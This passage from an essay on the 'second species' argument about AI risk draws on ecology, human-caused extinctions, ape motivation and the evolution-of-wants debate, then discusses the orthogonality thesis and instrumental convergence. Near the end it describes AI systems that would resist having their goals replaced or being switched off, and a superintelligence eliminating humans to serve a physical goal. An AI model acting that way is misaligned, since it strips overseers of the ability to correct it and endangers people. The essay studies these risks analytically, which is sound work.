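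Oxygen changed the climate as well as the air. Methane had helped to keep the planet warm when the young Sun was fainter, and oxygen reduced the amount of methane, both by reacting with it and by allowing more microbes to consume it. Lyons and colleagues think this loss may have contributed to a severe cooling between about 2.4 and 2.2 billion years ago. According to *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, ice reached close to the Equator in some of the glaciations of that period. On land, oxygen weathered pyrite into sulphate, which rivers carried to the sea. The deep ocean became permanently oxygenated only about 360 million years ago.

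Cyanobacteria may also have limited their own oxygen production. They depend on nitrogenase, an enzyme that turns nitrogen from the air into a form that cells can use, and oxygen disables it. Trost and colleagues propose that this kept oxygen at about 2% of the air for almost two billion years, compared with 21% now. If they are right, cyanobacteria stopped raising the oxygen level at roughly the point where it began to harm them. This kind of limit protects other species only if they can tolerate at least as much of the pollutant as the species that produces it.

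### Did the oxygen kill most existing life?

Before the event, life consisted of anaerobes, organisms that live without oxygen. Oxygen is dangerous to many of them because it picks up stray electrons inside the cell and becomes superoxide, a highly reactive molecule. Oxygen also damages the clusters of iron and sulphur atoms that many enzymes need to work. Cyanobacteria faced the problem first because they made oxygen inside their own cells. *How did life survive Earth's great oxygenation?* (2016) suggests that they coped at first by using existing chemical systems that happened to give some protection.

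Popular accounts often describe what followed as a mass extinction. *The strange history of atmospheric oxygen* calls it "one of the most disastrous biological events" in the planet's history. In Discover Magazine's *Earth's First Stable Dose of Oxygen Nearly Ended All Life*, the biogeochemist Simon Poulton says one could call it the biggest poisoning event of all. *Early‐Branching Cyanobacteria Grow Faster and Upregulate Superoxide Dismutase Activity* says more cautiously that scientists think oxygen caused large-scale extinction.

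Researchers can't count the species that lived before and after oxygen rose, because microbes rarely leave recognisable fossils and heat and pressure have altered most rocks of that age. The case for a mass extinction rests mainly on the chemistry of oxygen damage and on comparisons with living microbes. For example, *Microbial Diversity and Sulfur Cycling in an Early Earth Analogue* describes a modern site where microbes in oxygen-free, sulphur-rich conditions were far more diverse than those in the oxygen-exposed water. This suggests that oxygen shrank the range of places where such microbes could flourish, but it can't show how many lineages disappeared two billion years ago.

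Evidence suggests that oxygen also created opportunities for anaerobes. Many can use sulphate much as animals use oxygen, and the extra sulphate in the sea let them live in new ways in sea-floor sediments. Lyons and colleagues describe a broad expansion of anaerobic niches there, even though oxygen confined many ancient ways of life to sediments and isolated basins. Anaerobes are still common, and *Anaerobic animals from an ancient, anoxic ecological niche* reports that some animals live without oxygen. There is good evidence that oxygen displaced anaerobes from the planet's surface. A huge extinction is plausible, but nobody has measured one.

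Some reports of an ancient microbial die-off concern a different episode. Stanford's *Ancient die-off greater than the dinosaur extinction* describes a collapse after oxygen levels fell, hundreds of millions of years after they first rose. ScienceAlert reports that later evidence from Russian rocks has cast doubt on that account too.

Cyanobacteria have no brains and could not have known what oxygen would do. Premise 4 therefore doesn't depend on the successor being malicious or understanding the damage it causes. But the bacteria changed the environment so slowly that other microbes had hundreds of millions of years to adapt or find refuge. Intelligence can make dangerous changes much faster. Humans change landscapes within decades, which is too fast for most large animals to evolve a response.

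### Competition without hostility

One species can also displace another by using the same resource more efficiently. Suppose two grazing species, A and B, eat the same grass, and let R be the amount of grass in their field. Each population grows at a rate of bR − m, where b measures how well the species turns grass into offspring and m is its death rate. Both have a death rate of 0.1, but b is 0.02 for A and 0.05 for B. Births therefore balance deaths when R is 5 for A and when R is only 2 for B.

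If A is alone in the field, its numbers rise until grazing holds the grass at 5. Then a few B arrive. With this much grass, B grows at 0.05 × 5 − 0.1 = 0.15 per unit of time. As B multiplies, the grass declines to 2, where B stops growing. At that level A's growth rate is 0.02 × 2 − 0.1 = −0.06, so A shrinks by about 6% per unit of time and halves roughly every 12 units, even though B never attacks A and doesn't need to notice it.

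Ecologists call this competitive exclusion. When two species depend on one shared resource in the same stable place, the one that can survive on less of it eventually replaces the other. B's advantage in the example is efficiency, so it could replace A even if A were more intelligent.

A second resource can save A. Suppose A also eats shrubs that B can't digest, and each unit of shrub adds 0.03 to A's growth rate. When B has reduced the grass to 2, A needs another 0.06 to break even, so it can recover if there are more than 2 units of shrub.

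A separate habitat can also save A if B can't take it over. For example, a marsh might have the same kind of grass, but also diseases that raise B's death rate to 0.3 and leave A's at 0.1. In the marsh, B needs R to be 6 while A still needs only 5, so A outcompetes B. A fence around part of the original field would also protect A, but only while somebody maintained it.

The result changes again if B benefits A. Suppose B drives away predators, and a large herd of B reduces A's death rate below 0.04. A can then survive on less grass than B and begins to crowd B out. But as B becomes rarer, A loses some of its protection and its death rate rises. The two populations can stabilize with R at 2 and A's death rate at exactly 0.04. If A is useful to B instead, and B can plan ahead, B may feed A, as farmers feed cattle.

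Olejarz and colleagues apply similar reasoning to the Great Oxidation Event, but in their model one competitor's waste also destroys something the other needs. Both cyanobacteria and their older rivals need phosphate. The rivals also need dissolved iron or a similar source of electrons, and oxygen removes iron from the water by rusting it. The model assumes that the older bacteria have the advantage while iron is plentiful, with cyanobacteria surviving in a few favourable places such as lakes. The older bacteria can resist an invasion as long as

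f₁ − f₂ > (c + 1)(c − 1) / c,

where f₁ is the supply of iron, f₂ is the supply of phosphate and c is how fast cyanobacteria reproduce, all in the model's own units. In one set of simulations c is 10 and f₂ is 80, so the older bacteria lose their hold once the iron supply falls below 89.9.

The outcome depends on how quickly other chemical processes remove oxygen. If they remove it fast enough, the two kinds of bacteria coexist for a while and the changeover is gradual. If they remove it more slowly, oxygen builds up and the takeover is sudden. At the slower removal rate that Olejarz and colleagues simulate, their equations imply that the older bacteria could not return until the iron supply rose above about 98.8. Restoring it to 90, where they had been safe before the takeover, would not be enough. This is worrying for anyone who plans to correct a dangerous change after seeing its effects,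 although the result holds in the model under certain conditions and is not a general law of ecology.

### The human record

By weight, humans and their livestock have displaced most other mammals. *The Selfish Machine?*, by Boudry and Friederich, puts humans and livestock at more than 96% of mammal biomass. That is close to a 2018 estimate by Yinon Bar-On, Rob Phillips and Ron Milo, in which livestock made up about 60%, humans 36% and wild mammals 4%. In 2023 Lior Greenspoon and colleagues estimated the weight of wild mammals in more detail, at about 20 million tonnes on land and 40 million in the sea, compared with roughly 390 million tonnes of people and 630 million of livestock. On those figures, humans and livestock make up about 94% of the total, and wild land mammals together weigh about 2.5 kilograms per living person.

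Changes in total weight over time are more informative about harm than these percentages, because the wild share would fall if farmers raised more cattle, even if no wild animal died. In a 2025 study, Greenspoon and colleagues estimated that wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes in 1850, roughly as much as humans and domesticated mammals combined. The human and domesticated total has since grown to about 1,100 million tonnes, while the wild total has fallen by more than half.

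Crops and pasture now cover more than a third of the world's land, and most of that area is used to graze animals or grow their feed. In 2019 the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES), which assesses research for governments, estimated that species were dying out at least tens to hundreds of times faster than the average over the past 10 million years. It also estimated that about a million animal and plant species were at risk of extinction. That total is uncertain because it depends heavily on a tentative estimate that 10% of insect species are at risk.

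People have caused these losses in different ways, and the differences matter for premise 4. Hunting harms animals that people want to use or get rid of. European sailors first described Steller's sea cow, a huge relative of the manatee, in 1741, and hunters who killed it for meat had probably exterminated it by 1768. IPBES found that directly taking wild animals, mostly by fishing, had done more damage in the sea since 1970 than any other cause.

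On land, the leading cause was changes in land use. A farmer who clears a forest to grow soybeans may have nothing against the monkeys that live there. The farmer wants the ground, as B wanted the grass, but clearing the forest takes away the monkeys' food and shelter.

Side effects can harm a species without any conflict over a resource. In the 1990s, vets and farmers in India began giving cattle a cheap painkiller called diclofenac. Vultures that fed on the carcasses of treated cattle died of kidney failure, and the populations of three species fell by more than 95%. Nobody wanted the vultures' food or territory, and people had benefited from the way they cleared away dead animals. Researchers took years to find the cause. Jones and colleagues think unintended consequences like these are probably the main reason human engineering does so much environmental damage.

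Unlike a hunter, the farmer and the vet did not need to want anything from their victims or see them as a threat, so their cases are closer to premise 4 as people usually apply it to AI.

### The large mammals of the Ice Age

Humans may have changed the living world on a large scale long before they began farming. Between about 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, roughly two-thirds of the world's genera of large mammals disappeared, including mammoths, giant ground sloths and the rhinoceros-sized marsupial *Diprotodon*. Researchers have argued for decades over whether people or the changing climate caused these extinctions.

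The timing and location of the extinctions are evidence that humans caused them. Losses were heavy in Australia and the Americas, where animals had no experience of human hunters, and lightest in Africa, where they had evolved alongside people. Most of the lost lineages had also survived earlier swings between ice ages and warm periods. Mammoths lasted on Wrangel Island, north of Siberia, until about 4,000 years ago, thousands of years after they had vanished from the mainland. More recently, New Zealand's giant flightless birds, the moa, died out within a few centuries of the first people arriving, without any comparable change in climate.

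Defenders of the climate explanation answer that many North American losses coincided with abrupt warming and cooling at the end of the last ice age. Archaeologists have found convincing kill sites for only a few of the extinct species, mainly mammoths and mastodons. Changes in vegetation could also have removed the dry grassland that many large grazers needed. The dates are often too imprecise to show whether a population declined before or after people arrived.

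Large mammals breed slowly, so the shortage of kill sites is less of a problem for the human explanation than it seems. If a population can grow by 5% a year and hunters take 6%, it shrinks by about 1% a year. Hunters would barely notice the change from one season to the next, but after a century only about 37% of the animals would remain. The pattern across continents makes humans the more likely main cause, with climate making some populations easier to destroy. If so, small bands of people with stone weapons transformed whole continents without planning to.

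### Species that people protect

People have also helped some species recover from near extinction. In the early 1980s only about 250 mountain gorillas lived in the Virunga mountains, on the borders of Rwanda, Uganda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. By 2016 there were about 600. Rangers removed snares and guarded the gorillas, and vets treated sick and injured animals in the wild. Scientific interest, affection for gorillas and tourism helped bring in money for this work. Rwanda now charges most foreign visitors $1,500 for a permit to spend an hour with a gorilla family.

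Protecting the gorillas also harmed people. In 1991 Uganda turned forests where gorillas lived into national parks and evicted the Batwa, who had lived there by hunting and gathering. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, more than 200 rangers have died protecting Virunga National Park. The success is also limited, because most of the world's gorillas belong to the western lowland subspecies, which is still declining because of poaching, disease and forest loss.

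Whales gained protection on a much larger scale. Whalers killed almost three million of them in the twentieth century, and in 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to suspend commercial whaling. Campaigners had persuaded much of the public that whales were worth saving for their own sake. But there were also few whales left to catch, and petroleum products and vegetable oils had replaced whale oil for most uses, so most countries gave up little by stopping. The humpbacks that breed off Brazil have since recovered from a few hundred to about 25,000.

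These cases show that a dominant species does not always ruin its neighbours. They also show how much the weaker species depends on what the dominant one happens to value, and on how much the dominant one must give up to protect it. The North Atlantic right whale has had legal protection from hunters since the 1930s, yet fewer than 400 remain. Ships still hit the whales and fishing ropes entangle them, and preventing this would require slower ships and costly changes to fishing gear.

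## Did humans come to want different things from their ancestors?

According to premise 3, a successor would want different things than humans do. To see whether human evolution supports this, we can compare what humans want with what other apes want and with what natural selection favoured.

The last ancestor that humans shared with chimpanzees lived roughly six to eight million years ago, and nobody can observe what it wanted, so researchers compare living species. If humans, chimpanzees, gorillas and orangutans all want something, the ancestor probably wanted it too. If only humans want it, the desire probably arose later, although the other apes could have lost it.

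### Wants that humans share with other apes

Humans and other great apes have many of the same motives for eating, mating, avoiding predators, staying in a group, caring for their young and retaliating against attackers, according to Tomasello (2023), in *Differences in the Social Motivations and Emotions of Humans*. Apes also compete for rank and form alliances to win it. In Tomasello's view, humans added a set of motives for cooperating.

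Several experiments suggest that young children want different things from chimpanzees. When they could get the same food alone or with a partner, chimpanzees had no preference, but children overwhelmingly chose to work together. When two partners collaborated and one ended up with most of the food, children handed over enough to even things out, but chimpanzees did not. In another experiment, which used pupil size to measure arousal, children who saw an adult in need of help calmed down equally whether they or somebody else helped, so they seemed to want the adult to be helped. Chimpanzees also help, but they were more satisfied when they gave the help themselves, presumably because they wanted the credit.

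These children had grown up among adults who teach sharing, so the experiments can't cleanly separate evolved motives from learned ones. The distinction matters less for an argument about what a successor would want than it does in biology, because a learned goal affects the neighbours as much as an inherited one.

### Would a chimpanzee refuse an unfair offer?

The best-known test of fairness is the ultimatum game. One player, the proposer, suggests how to split a sum of money with a stranger. If the stranger accepts, both keep their shares; otherwise, both get nothing. Somebody who cared only about money would accept anything above zero. But people usually refuse offers below 20%, and proposers typically offer 40 to 50%, although this varies between cultures.

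*Chimpanzees Are Rational Maximizers in an Ultimatum Game* (Jensen, Call and Tomasello, 2007) tested 11 chimpanzees on a simpler version of the game. The proposer chose between two trays of raisins and pulled one halfway to the cages. The responder could pull it the rest of the way, so that both could eat, or leave it for a minute, in which case neither did. One tray always held eight raisins for the proposer and two for the responder (8/2). The split on the other tray changed from game to game. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003) had offered people the same choices.

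| What the proposer could have offered instead | Chimpanzees who refused 8/2 | People who refused 8/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5/5 | 5% | 44% |
| 2/8 | 7% | 27% |
| 8/2 (no real choice) | 11% | 18% |
| 10/0 | 14% | 9% |

People refused offers most often when the proposer could have split the money evenly and didn't. Chimpanzees refused slightly less often in that situation, but the differences were too small to be statistically reliable. Chimpanzee proposers chose the 8/2 tray over the even one 75% of the time. Responders apparently didn't mind getting less than their partner. They threw tantrums or made aggressive displays in fewer than 2% of trials, compared with 40% when an earlier experiment took food away from the same animals.

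Responders also accepted more than half of the offers that gave them nothing, and Jensen and colleagues think this was partly because the animals found it hard not to pull a rod within reach. This weakens the experiment, because a pull made for that reason is little evidence of whether the animal finds the offer fair.

Proctor, Williamson and colleagues (2013) reached the opposite conclusion in *Chimpanzees play the ultimatum game*. A proposer chose between two tokens, one for an equal split of six pieces of banana and one for a 5:1 split, and passed the chosen token to a partner, who could exchange it for the food. Proposers chose the equal split more often when they needed the partner's cooperation. But only six chimpanzees took part, and no partner ever refused an offer, as Yong (2013) reports in *Do chimpanzees care about fairness?* Jensen told Yong there was no sign that the proposers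 knew a refusal was possible. Proctor replied that this made their increased generosity all the more striking.

Apes do refuse unequal offers when refusing gets them more food. In *Chimpanzees and bonobos use social leverage in an ultimatum game* (Sánchez-Amaro and Rossano, 2021), proposers could keep five of six pieces of food or split them evenly. In some sessions, the responder could turn down the offer and take two pieces from a separate compartment, which left the proposer with none. Responders used this option to reject unequal offers, and proposers made fairer ones. Self-interest is enough to explain that, because two pieces are better than one. In *Chimpanzees engage in competitive altruism in a triadic ultimatum game* (Sánchez-Amaro, Maurits and Haun, 2024), chimpanzees raised their offers when two proposers competed for the same responder, which self-interest also explains.

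Researchers have also tested whether animals refuse food because a companion is getting something better. In a 2003 experiment, capuchin monkeys refused cucumber when their neighbours got grapes. Ritov, Völter and colleagues (2024), in *No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals*, reanalysed the original data from 23 such studies, with 60,430 observations of 18 species. They separated resentment of a companion's luck from disappointment at seeing a grape and not getting it, and found no evidence of resentment. Bonobos may be an exception. In *Bonobos respond aversively to unequal reward distributions*, Radovanović, Lorskens and colleagues (2025) report that six zoo bonobos refused more often to take part when their partners got better food, and that disappointment with the human experimenter did not explain this. But a dislike of inequality only partly explained the results of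 their second experiment, and they studied only six animals, all from one social group. A dislike of getting less may therefore be older than humans. There is much stronger evidence that giving up money to punish an unfair stranger is peculiar to humans.

### Old drives and new outcomes

It is harder to test in experiments whether apes want knowledge, art or religion. Chimpanzees are curious, and a captive one named Congo made about 400 drawings and paintings in the 1950s, but nobody has seen a wild ape make a picture. On the Indonesian island of Sulawesi, people painted a pig with human-like figures at least 51,200 years ago. Some people now spend their working lives studying prime numbers, and others give up sex and children for a religious vocation.

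These pursuits may draw on older drives. Kaj Sotala, a writer on AI risk, suggests in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (2023) that people play computer games for much the same reasons the first hunter-gatherers had for their pastimes, such as company, a good story or a feeling of competence. Rivalry and the wish to belong probably helped motivate people to build cathedrals too. But old drives can serve new goals, since no earlier ape tried to build a cathedral.

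Humans have harmed gorillas most by pursuing something all apes want, though. Farmers clear forest mainly to grow food. Sympathy and scientific curiosity, which are unusually strong in humans, are among the reasons people fund the rangers. The human case therefore supports the claim that a successor's goals can differ, but it doesn't suggest that the differences are what makes the successor dangerous. It is also a poor guide to how different an AI's goals would be, because humans inherited hunger, fear and attachment to their young from the ancestor they shared with chimpanzees, whereas an AI gets anything like these only from how people build and train it.

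### Chimpanzees and bonobos

Chimpanzees and bonobos are each other's closest relatives. In a 2010 comparison by Esther Herrmann and others, chimpanzees did better with tools and bonobos did better at some social tasks, which gives little reason to call either species more intelligent. Yet their societies are very different. Males dominate chimpanzee groups, and chimpanzees sometimes kill infants and members of neighbouring groups. Bonobo females generally have high status, and *Great Ape Childhoods* (2025) notes that researchers had reported no lethal aggression among bonobos. If goals depended on intelligence alone, we would not expect the two species to differ this much.

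Part of the contrast between chimpanzees and bonobos is exaggerated. *Chimpanzees are not more aggressive than bonobos but target sexes differently* (Bryon, Roth and colleagues, 2026) recorded 3,243 aggressive acts among 189 apes in 22 zoo groups and found no overall difference between the species, though they differed in who attacked whom. Male chimpanzees were more aggressive than females, while male and female bonobos were about equally aggressive, and bonobo females attacked males far more than chimpanzee females did. Aggression also varied a great deal between groups of the same species. Studies of wild apes have produced conflicting results. Male bonobos at Kokolopori, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, were about three times as aggressive as male chimpanzees at Gombe in Tanzania, but a comparison of another pair of sites found the reverse for physical attacks.

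Bonobo females are smaller than males and get their power by forming coalitions. *Drivers of female power in bonobos* (2025) draws on 30 years of records from six wild communities. Females aimed 85% of their coalitions at males, and they ranked higher relative to males when they formed coalitions more often.

The usual explanation for these differences is ecological. Bonobos have plentiful, evenly spread food and no gorillas to compete with, so females can stay together and support one another. They could then have favoured less aggressive males as mates, which would have made males gentler over many generations. Chimpanzee food is patchier, which raises competition and helps males to dominate. This is plausible, but *Attractiveness of female sexual signaling predicts differences in female grouping patterns* found that food had only a limited influence on how bonobos associate, and that female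 sexual signals better explained the difference from chimpanzees. The current food supply also can't be the whole cause, because zoo keepers feed both species and the females still behaved differently. Ecology may have shaped inherited temperaments long ago, but that is much harder to check.

The two species are good evidence that level of intelligence doesn't determine social behaviour, and weaker evidence that ecology does. They also differ more in their methods than in what they ultimately want, since both seek food, mates and rank. By analogy, two equally capable AI systems might treat people quite differently because they developed under different conditions. Neither species has become much more intelligent since they separated, so comparing them can't show whether a large gain in intelligence would itself change what an animal wants.

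### The argument from inclusive fitness

The other comparison is between what humans want and inclusive fitness, which selection has favoured throughout human history. People are now intelligent enough to understand inclusive fitness and try to maximise it, but hardly anybody does. Eliezer Yudkowsky points out in *Thou Art Godshatter* that nobody had an explicit concept of inclusive genetic fitness before the twentieth century, and that people feel no instinctive revulsion towards condoms.

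The United Nations estimated in 2024 that women were having an average of about 2.25 children, down from about five in the 1960s. A population needs roughly 2.1 to replace itself, and more than half of all countries are below that. South Korea's average was 0.75 in 2024. If it stayed there, each generation would be little more than a third the size of the one before. Close to a billion women use some form of contraception.

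In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute asks readers to imagine an offer to replace their enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a more efficient mechanism for finding safe, well-stocked places to live. Someone who cared only about fitness would accept. They would also agree to die on the spot and be replaced by something that used the same atoms to spread their genes. Most people find this abhorrent. They love their children, but they would still love them if the children somehow swapped their genomes for silicon.

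People who wanted to spread their genes would also behave very differently from any known population. Men would compete to donate sperm. In a comment on Soares's essay, Ben Pace suggested that women could have their eggs removed and pay or persuade others to bear the children, which might give many women 50 to 100 children and a few tens of thousands. Shoshannah Tekofsky replied that a woman who did this would face a fierce social backlash, and that some people do plan their lives around the number and quality of their offspring. But parents who wanted only descendants would willingly raise many poor, unhappy children if that produced more grandchildren, and few parents would consider doing so.

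Soares also argues that the future would not be particularly good if an AI cared about goodness only in the way that humans care about fitness, though he acknowledges that this is more controversial. Love of sex and love of children reliably produced descendants on the ancestral savannah, but did so less reliably once people had more options. Similarly, an AI that helped people during training because helping satisfied some other want might stop helping once it could satisfy that want in another way.

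### Was fitness ever the target?

Sotala thinks this argument starts from a mistake about evolution. Suppose a breeder who likes pale moths has 100 of them. The gene for colour has a pale version and a dark version, and the moths carry 120 pale copies and 80 dark ones. The breeder lets all 36 of the palest moths reproduce, along with 36 of the 48 in-between ones and 8 of the 16 darkest. If each chosen moth passes on 100 copies of the gene, the next generation has 5,400 pale copies and 2,600 dark ones. The pale version's fitness is 5,400/120 = 45, and the dark version's is 2,600/80 = 32.5.

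The breeder was aiming at paleness, and the two numbers show how strongly, so it would be odd to say that the aim was fitness. Sotala argues that natural selection works the same way, except that what it selects for keeps changing. Some bacteria make a poison and an antidote to it. While these bacteria are rare, the poison kills their rivals and they spread. Once every survivor has the antidote, the poison is a waste of energy and selection removes it. The antidote then becomes useless and disappears too, which makes the poison worth having again. Because selection has favoured opposite traits at different times, Sotala sees no single target that a mind could have adopted as its goal.

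On this view, people still want the things that selection gave them, including sex, children and the safety of those children. Contraception is a poor example of a change in what people want because they limited their families long before it existed. In the anthropological work that Sotala quotes, Aché foragers in Paraguay killed about a fifth of their children, and among the Ayoreo of Bolivia, 54 of 141 births during one period of fieldwork ended in infanticide. Foragers on the move can carry only a limited number of infants, while farmers tend to want more children because children can work. Sotala also cites a 2022 survey in which 22% of respondents neither had children nor wanted any, so the other 78% either had children or wanted them. An AI trained consistently for one thing might therefore stay closer to it than humans, who acquired a mixture of competing wants.

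A reader's reply beneath the essay identifies a weakness in the moth example. The breeder chooses a colour, which then determines fitness, whereas in nature fitness determines the colour. Moths darkened on sooty trees because dark moths survived, and they would have become paler if pale ones had. The changing targets have survival and reproduction in common. The reader compares this to training a program to play Go against copies of itself, where a tactic may succeed early and fail later although the aim is always to win.

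In reply, Sotala distinguished two versions of the argument. The modest version is that a want persists even when circumstances change and it no longer has the effects that made selection favour it. Sotala accepts this. The ambitious version, which Sotala rejects, is that humans have departed so far from what selection favoured that we should expect a trained AI to become unrecognisable. The reader thought the modest version was enough to justify worry. By then they largely agreed about biology. The remaining question was how far an AI's behaviour would drift, which can't be estimated from human birth rates.

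### Eight billion humans

Jacob Cannell's *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023) argues that human evolution is an example of successful alignment. If evolution has a score, Cannell reasons, it must be something like the number of copies of a species' genes, and by that measure humans are extraordinarily successful. There are more than eight billion people and fewer than 300,000 wild chimpanzees, a ratio of over 25,000 to one. Cannell thinks it doesn't matter that individual humans don't consciously pursue fitness. He also argues that if large brains tended to make species stop reproducing, there should be traces of intelligent species that died out this way, such as ruined cities built by elephants or dinosaurs, and nobody has found any.

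Several readers objected that selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, not large populations, so a gene can spread even as the population shrinks. Suppose that individuals without a certain gene leave 1.1 − 0.3p surviving offspring each, where p is the share of the population that carries the gene, and that carriers always leave 10% more. (This ignores the complications of sex.) While the gene is rare, everybody leaves more than one offspring and the population grows. The carriers' advantage spreads the gene until p is 1. By then each carrier leaves only 0.8 × 1.1 = 0.88 offspring, so the population shrinks by 12% a generation and selection for the gene may drive the species to extinction.

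Cannell replied that selection also acts on groups and whole species, and that humans are a success on any reasonable measure. The objectors are right about how selection mostly works, but a weaker version of Cannell's point is still true. Agents can serve an outcome very well without aiming at it, and somebody who built an AI to help people might be satisfied with that.

Humans' reproductive success may not last. Farming, sanitation and medicine kept more children alive, and for a time people went on having large families. As they became richer and gained more control over reproduction, they had fewer children. The United Nations expects the world's population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s and then decline. This fits Soares's fear that as an agent becomes more capable, its wants diverge further from the outcome they once served. The trend might also reverse, because people who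 strongly want children leave more descendants. If that desire is partly heritable, selection should strengthen it over many generations. This is little comfort about AI, because a system could act on its goals long before any such correction took effect.

### Evolution has no goals to betray

One objection is that humans can't have let evolution down, because evolution never wanted anything. Soares accepts this but doesn't find it reassuring. People have no reason to care what evolution would have wanted, and an AI might likewise see human wishes as too incoherent to count as clear goals, and not care about them even if they were clear.

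*The Evolution Argument Sucks* (2026) raises the more damaging objection that evolution never had the chance to give people such a goal. Selection acts on genomes, which hold instructions for growing a brain. Instructions of that length could not guarantee that every adult, in any environment, would care about something as abstract as genetic fitness. Evolution's failure at an impossible task is weak evidence that people will fail when they adjust an artificial mind directly. The essay also disputes how far humans have strayed. It argues that the gene that matters for selection is an inherited trait, not a particular molecule, and that most people do want a future that contains people like themselves.

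Pope rejects human history as evidence for a sudden leap in AI abilities, and rejects it here for a similar reason. In the discussion under Soares's essay, Pope argues that selection shaped how brains learn and what they find rewarding, while values form during a lifetime. Since ancestral humans had no concept of inclusive fitness, no gene could have spread by making them value it. Pope compares instilling a particular value through selection to landing a plane at a particular airport when you can change only the shape of its fuselage before take-off. James Payor replies that AI training doesn't act on a separate compartment of values either, but makes whatever small changes improve the results, and may produce a similar muddle.

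Even *The Evolution Argument Sucks* accepts the weakest conclusion, that selecting for one thing can produce agents that want something else. This refutes the claim that rewarding good behaviour guarantees good goals, but it does not show how likely the same outcome is with AI.

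## Does greater intelligence change what an agent wants?

Comparing animals can't settle whether a large gain in intelligence would by itself change an agent's goals, so philosophers have tried to reason from what intelligence is. They ask whether it makes some ultimate goals more likely than others, and whether agents with very different ultimate goals would still pursue some of the same things as means to those goals.

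### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, proposes the orthogonality thesis, which holds that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on what its final goal could be. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. A superintelligent agent could care about human welfare, or only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Bostrom allows a few exceptions. An intelligent agent that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long, and a very simple system might lack the memory to hold a complicated goal.

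The thesis is plausible because intelligence here means only skill at finding means to ends. A good navigator can plot a course to any port, but that skill doesn't determine which port to choose. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume defended a related idea, that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act. Believing there is water in a glass leads you to drink it only if you also want water. If Hume was right, an agent could learn every fact without acquiring a new final goal.

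Bostrom's thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong and some beliefs do motivate people on their own. An agent with a strong enough desire for something else could ignore those beliefs, or it might become extremely intelligent without ever forming them. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends the narrower claim that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist. That is enough for the second species argument, which doesn't depend on what unintelligent agents could want.

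The orthogonality thesis gives no probability that an AI's goals will differ from ours. Bostrom says in a footnote that it concerns what is logically possible, not how easily people could give a superintelligence a particular goal. Similarly, a piano can produce almost any sequence of notes, but recitals are rarely random noise because pianists choose what to play. Bostrom also thinks it is probably easier to build a superintelligence that values only the digits of pi than one that values human welfare, but that is a separate claim about engineering. The hope that intelligence guarantees good goals is one reason to doubt premise 3. The thesis removes that reason but doesn't show that the premise is true.

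### Would a wiser agent discover morality?

Some people hope that a sufficiently wise agent would work out what is right and then do it. On this view, a superintelligent successor might treat us better than we treat gorillas. For this to happen, there would have to be moral truths that hold regardless of what anyone wants. Intelligence would have to lead the agent to those truths, and understanding them would have to change its behaviour.

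History gives this hope some support, since moral arguments helped turn people against slavery and cruelty to animals. But the people they persuaded already cared about suffering to some extent, so the arguments may have widened an existing concern instead of creating a new one. An AI might not have that concern to begin with.

Bostrom replies with the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about pain normally, except that he doesn't care at all about pain on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache next Wednesday. Parfit considers this irrational, but the man could still be an excellent planner, for example by scheduling all his dental work for Tuesdays. Similarly, even if a fully rational agent would have to be moral, an agent could have all the planning ability that makes it powerful but lack whatever else it needs to grasp moral truths.

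This argument is a good answer to anyone who thinks a powerful, immoral agent is impossible. It doesn't show that planning ability and moral understanding are unlikely to develop together. They might develop together if both depend on general skills such as imagining another point of view. But some very capable people have behaved terribly, so any connection is too loose to rely on.

### Goals that stop making sense

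Greater understanding might also undermine an old goal without supplying a better one. Tegmark (2014), in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, imagines an AI whose programmers tell it to maximise the number of people whose souls go to heaven. It starts by encouraging compassion and church attendance. Then it reaches a complete scientific understanding of human beings and discovers that there are no souls, so nothing it could do would count as success or failure. Tegmark thinks that other goals, such as maximising the meaningfulness of human life, might also turn out to be undefined.

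This is a problem for the common expectation that an intelligent agent would protect its goals. The expectation is reasonable, since few people would accept a brain implant that raised their IQ if they knew it would make them want to kill their families. But an agent also has reason to improve its understanding of the world, and it can't know beforehand which discoveries will undermine its goals. Tegmark adds that people often change their goals as they grow up and learn, and that nobody has found a level of intelligence at which this stops.

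Bostrom acknowledges that an agent might translate an old goal into its new picture of the world. People who learned that the Earth turns could still enjoy watching the sun "rise". A goal about souls is harder to translate, because the AI could decide to make people kinder, to preserve their memories or to do nothing, and its original instruction doesn't settle which. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), a commentary on his later book, notes that Bostrom's replies to critics appeal to overwhelming and stable final goals. Tegmark's example suggests that some goals can't be stable in an agent that keeps learning.

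Tegmark's view is less reassuring than the idea of moral convergence. He thinks the only goals we could now program that are certain to stay well defined are physical ones, such as maximising the universe's computing capacity. Humans are not the best arrangement of matter for any such goal, so a superintelligence could achieve more of it by eliminating us.

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, go further and argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals at all. An agent that drops a goal no longer has it, so it isn't failing to pursue any of its goals. One reply is that an agent can foresee, while it still wants to plant trees, that fewer trees will exist if it stops wanting to plant them. This seems to give it a reason to prevent the change, but it would have no such reason to guard against a change it didn't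 foresee.

### Why different goals might require the same means

Even if we can't predict an AI's final goals, we might predict some of its methods. In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would have "basic drives", which he defined as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom develops the idea but avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Most people feel no urge to file tax returns, but they do it because not filing would cause trouble for their other plans.

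Suppose one AI wants to calculate digits of pi and another wants to plant trees. Russell's point about the off switch applies to both, and each would also probably achieve less if people replaced its goal. More energy, better technology and better reasoning would help both.

A modest goal doesn't necessarily remove these incentives. Bostrom imagines an AI that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to count them again and again. Each count would add less certainty than the one before, but the AI might continue forever if counting had no downside for it and there was nothing it would rather do.

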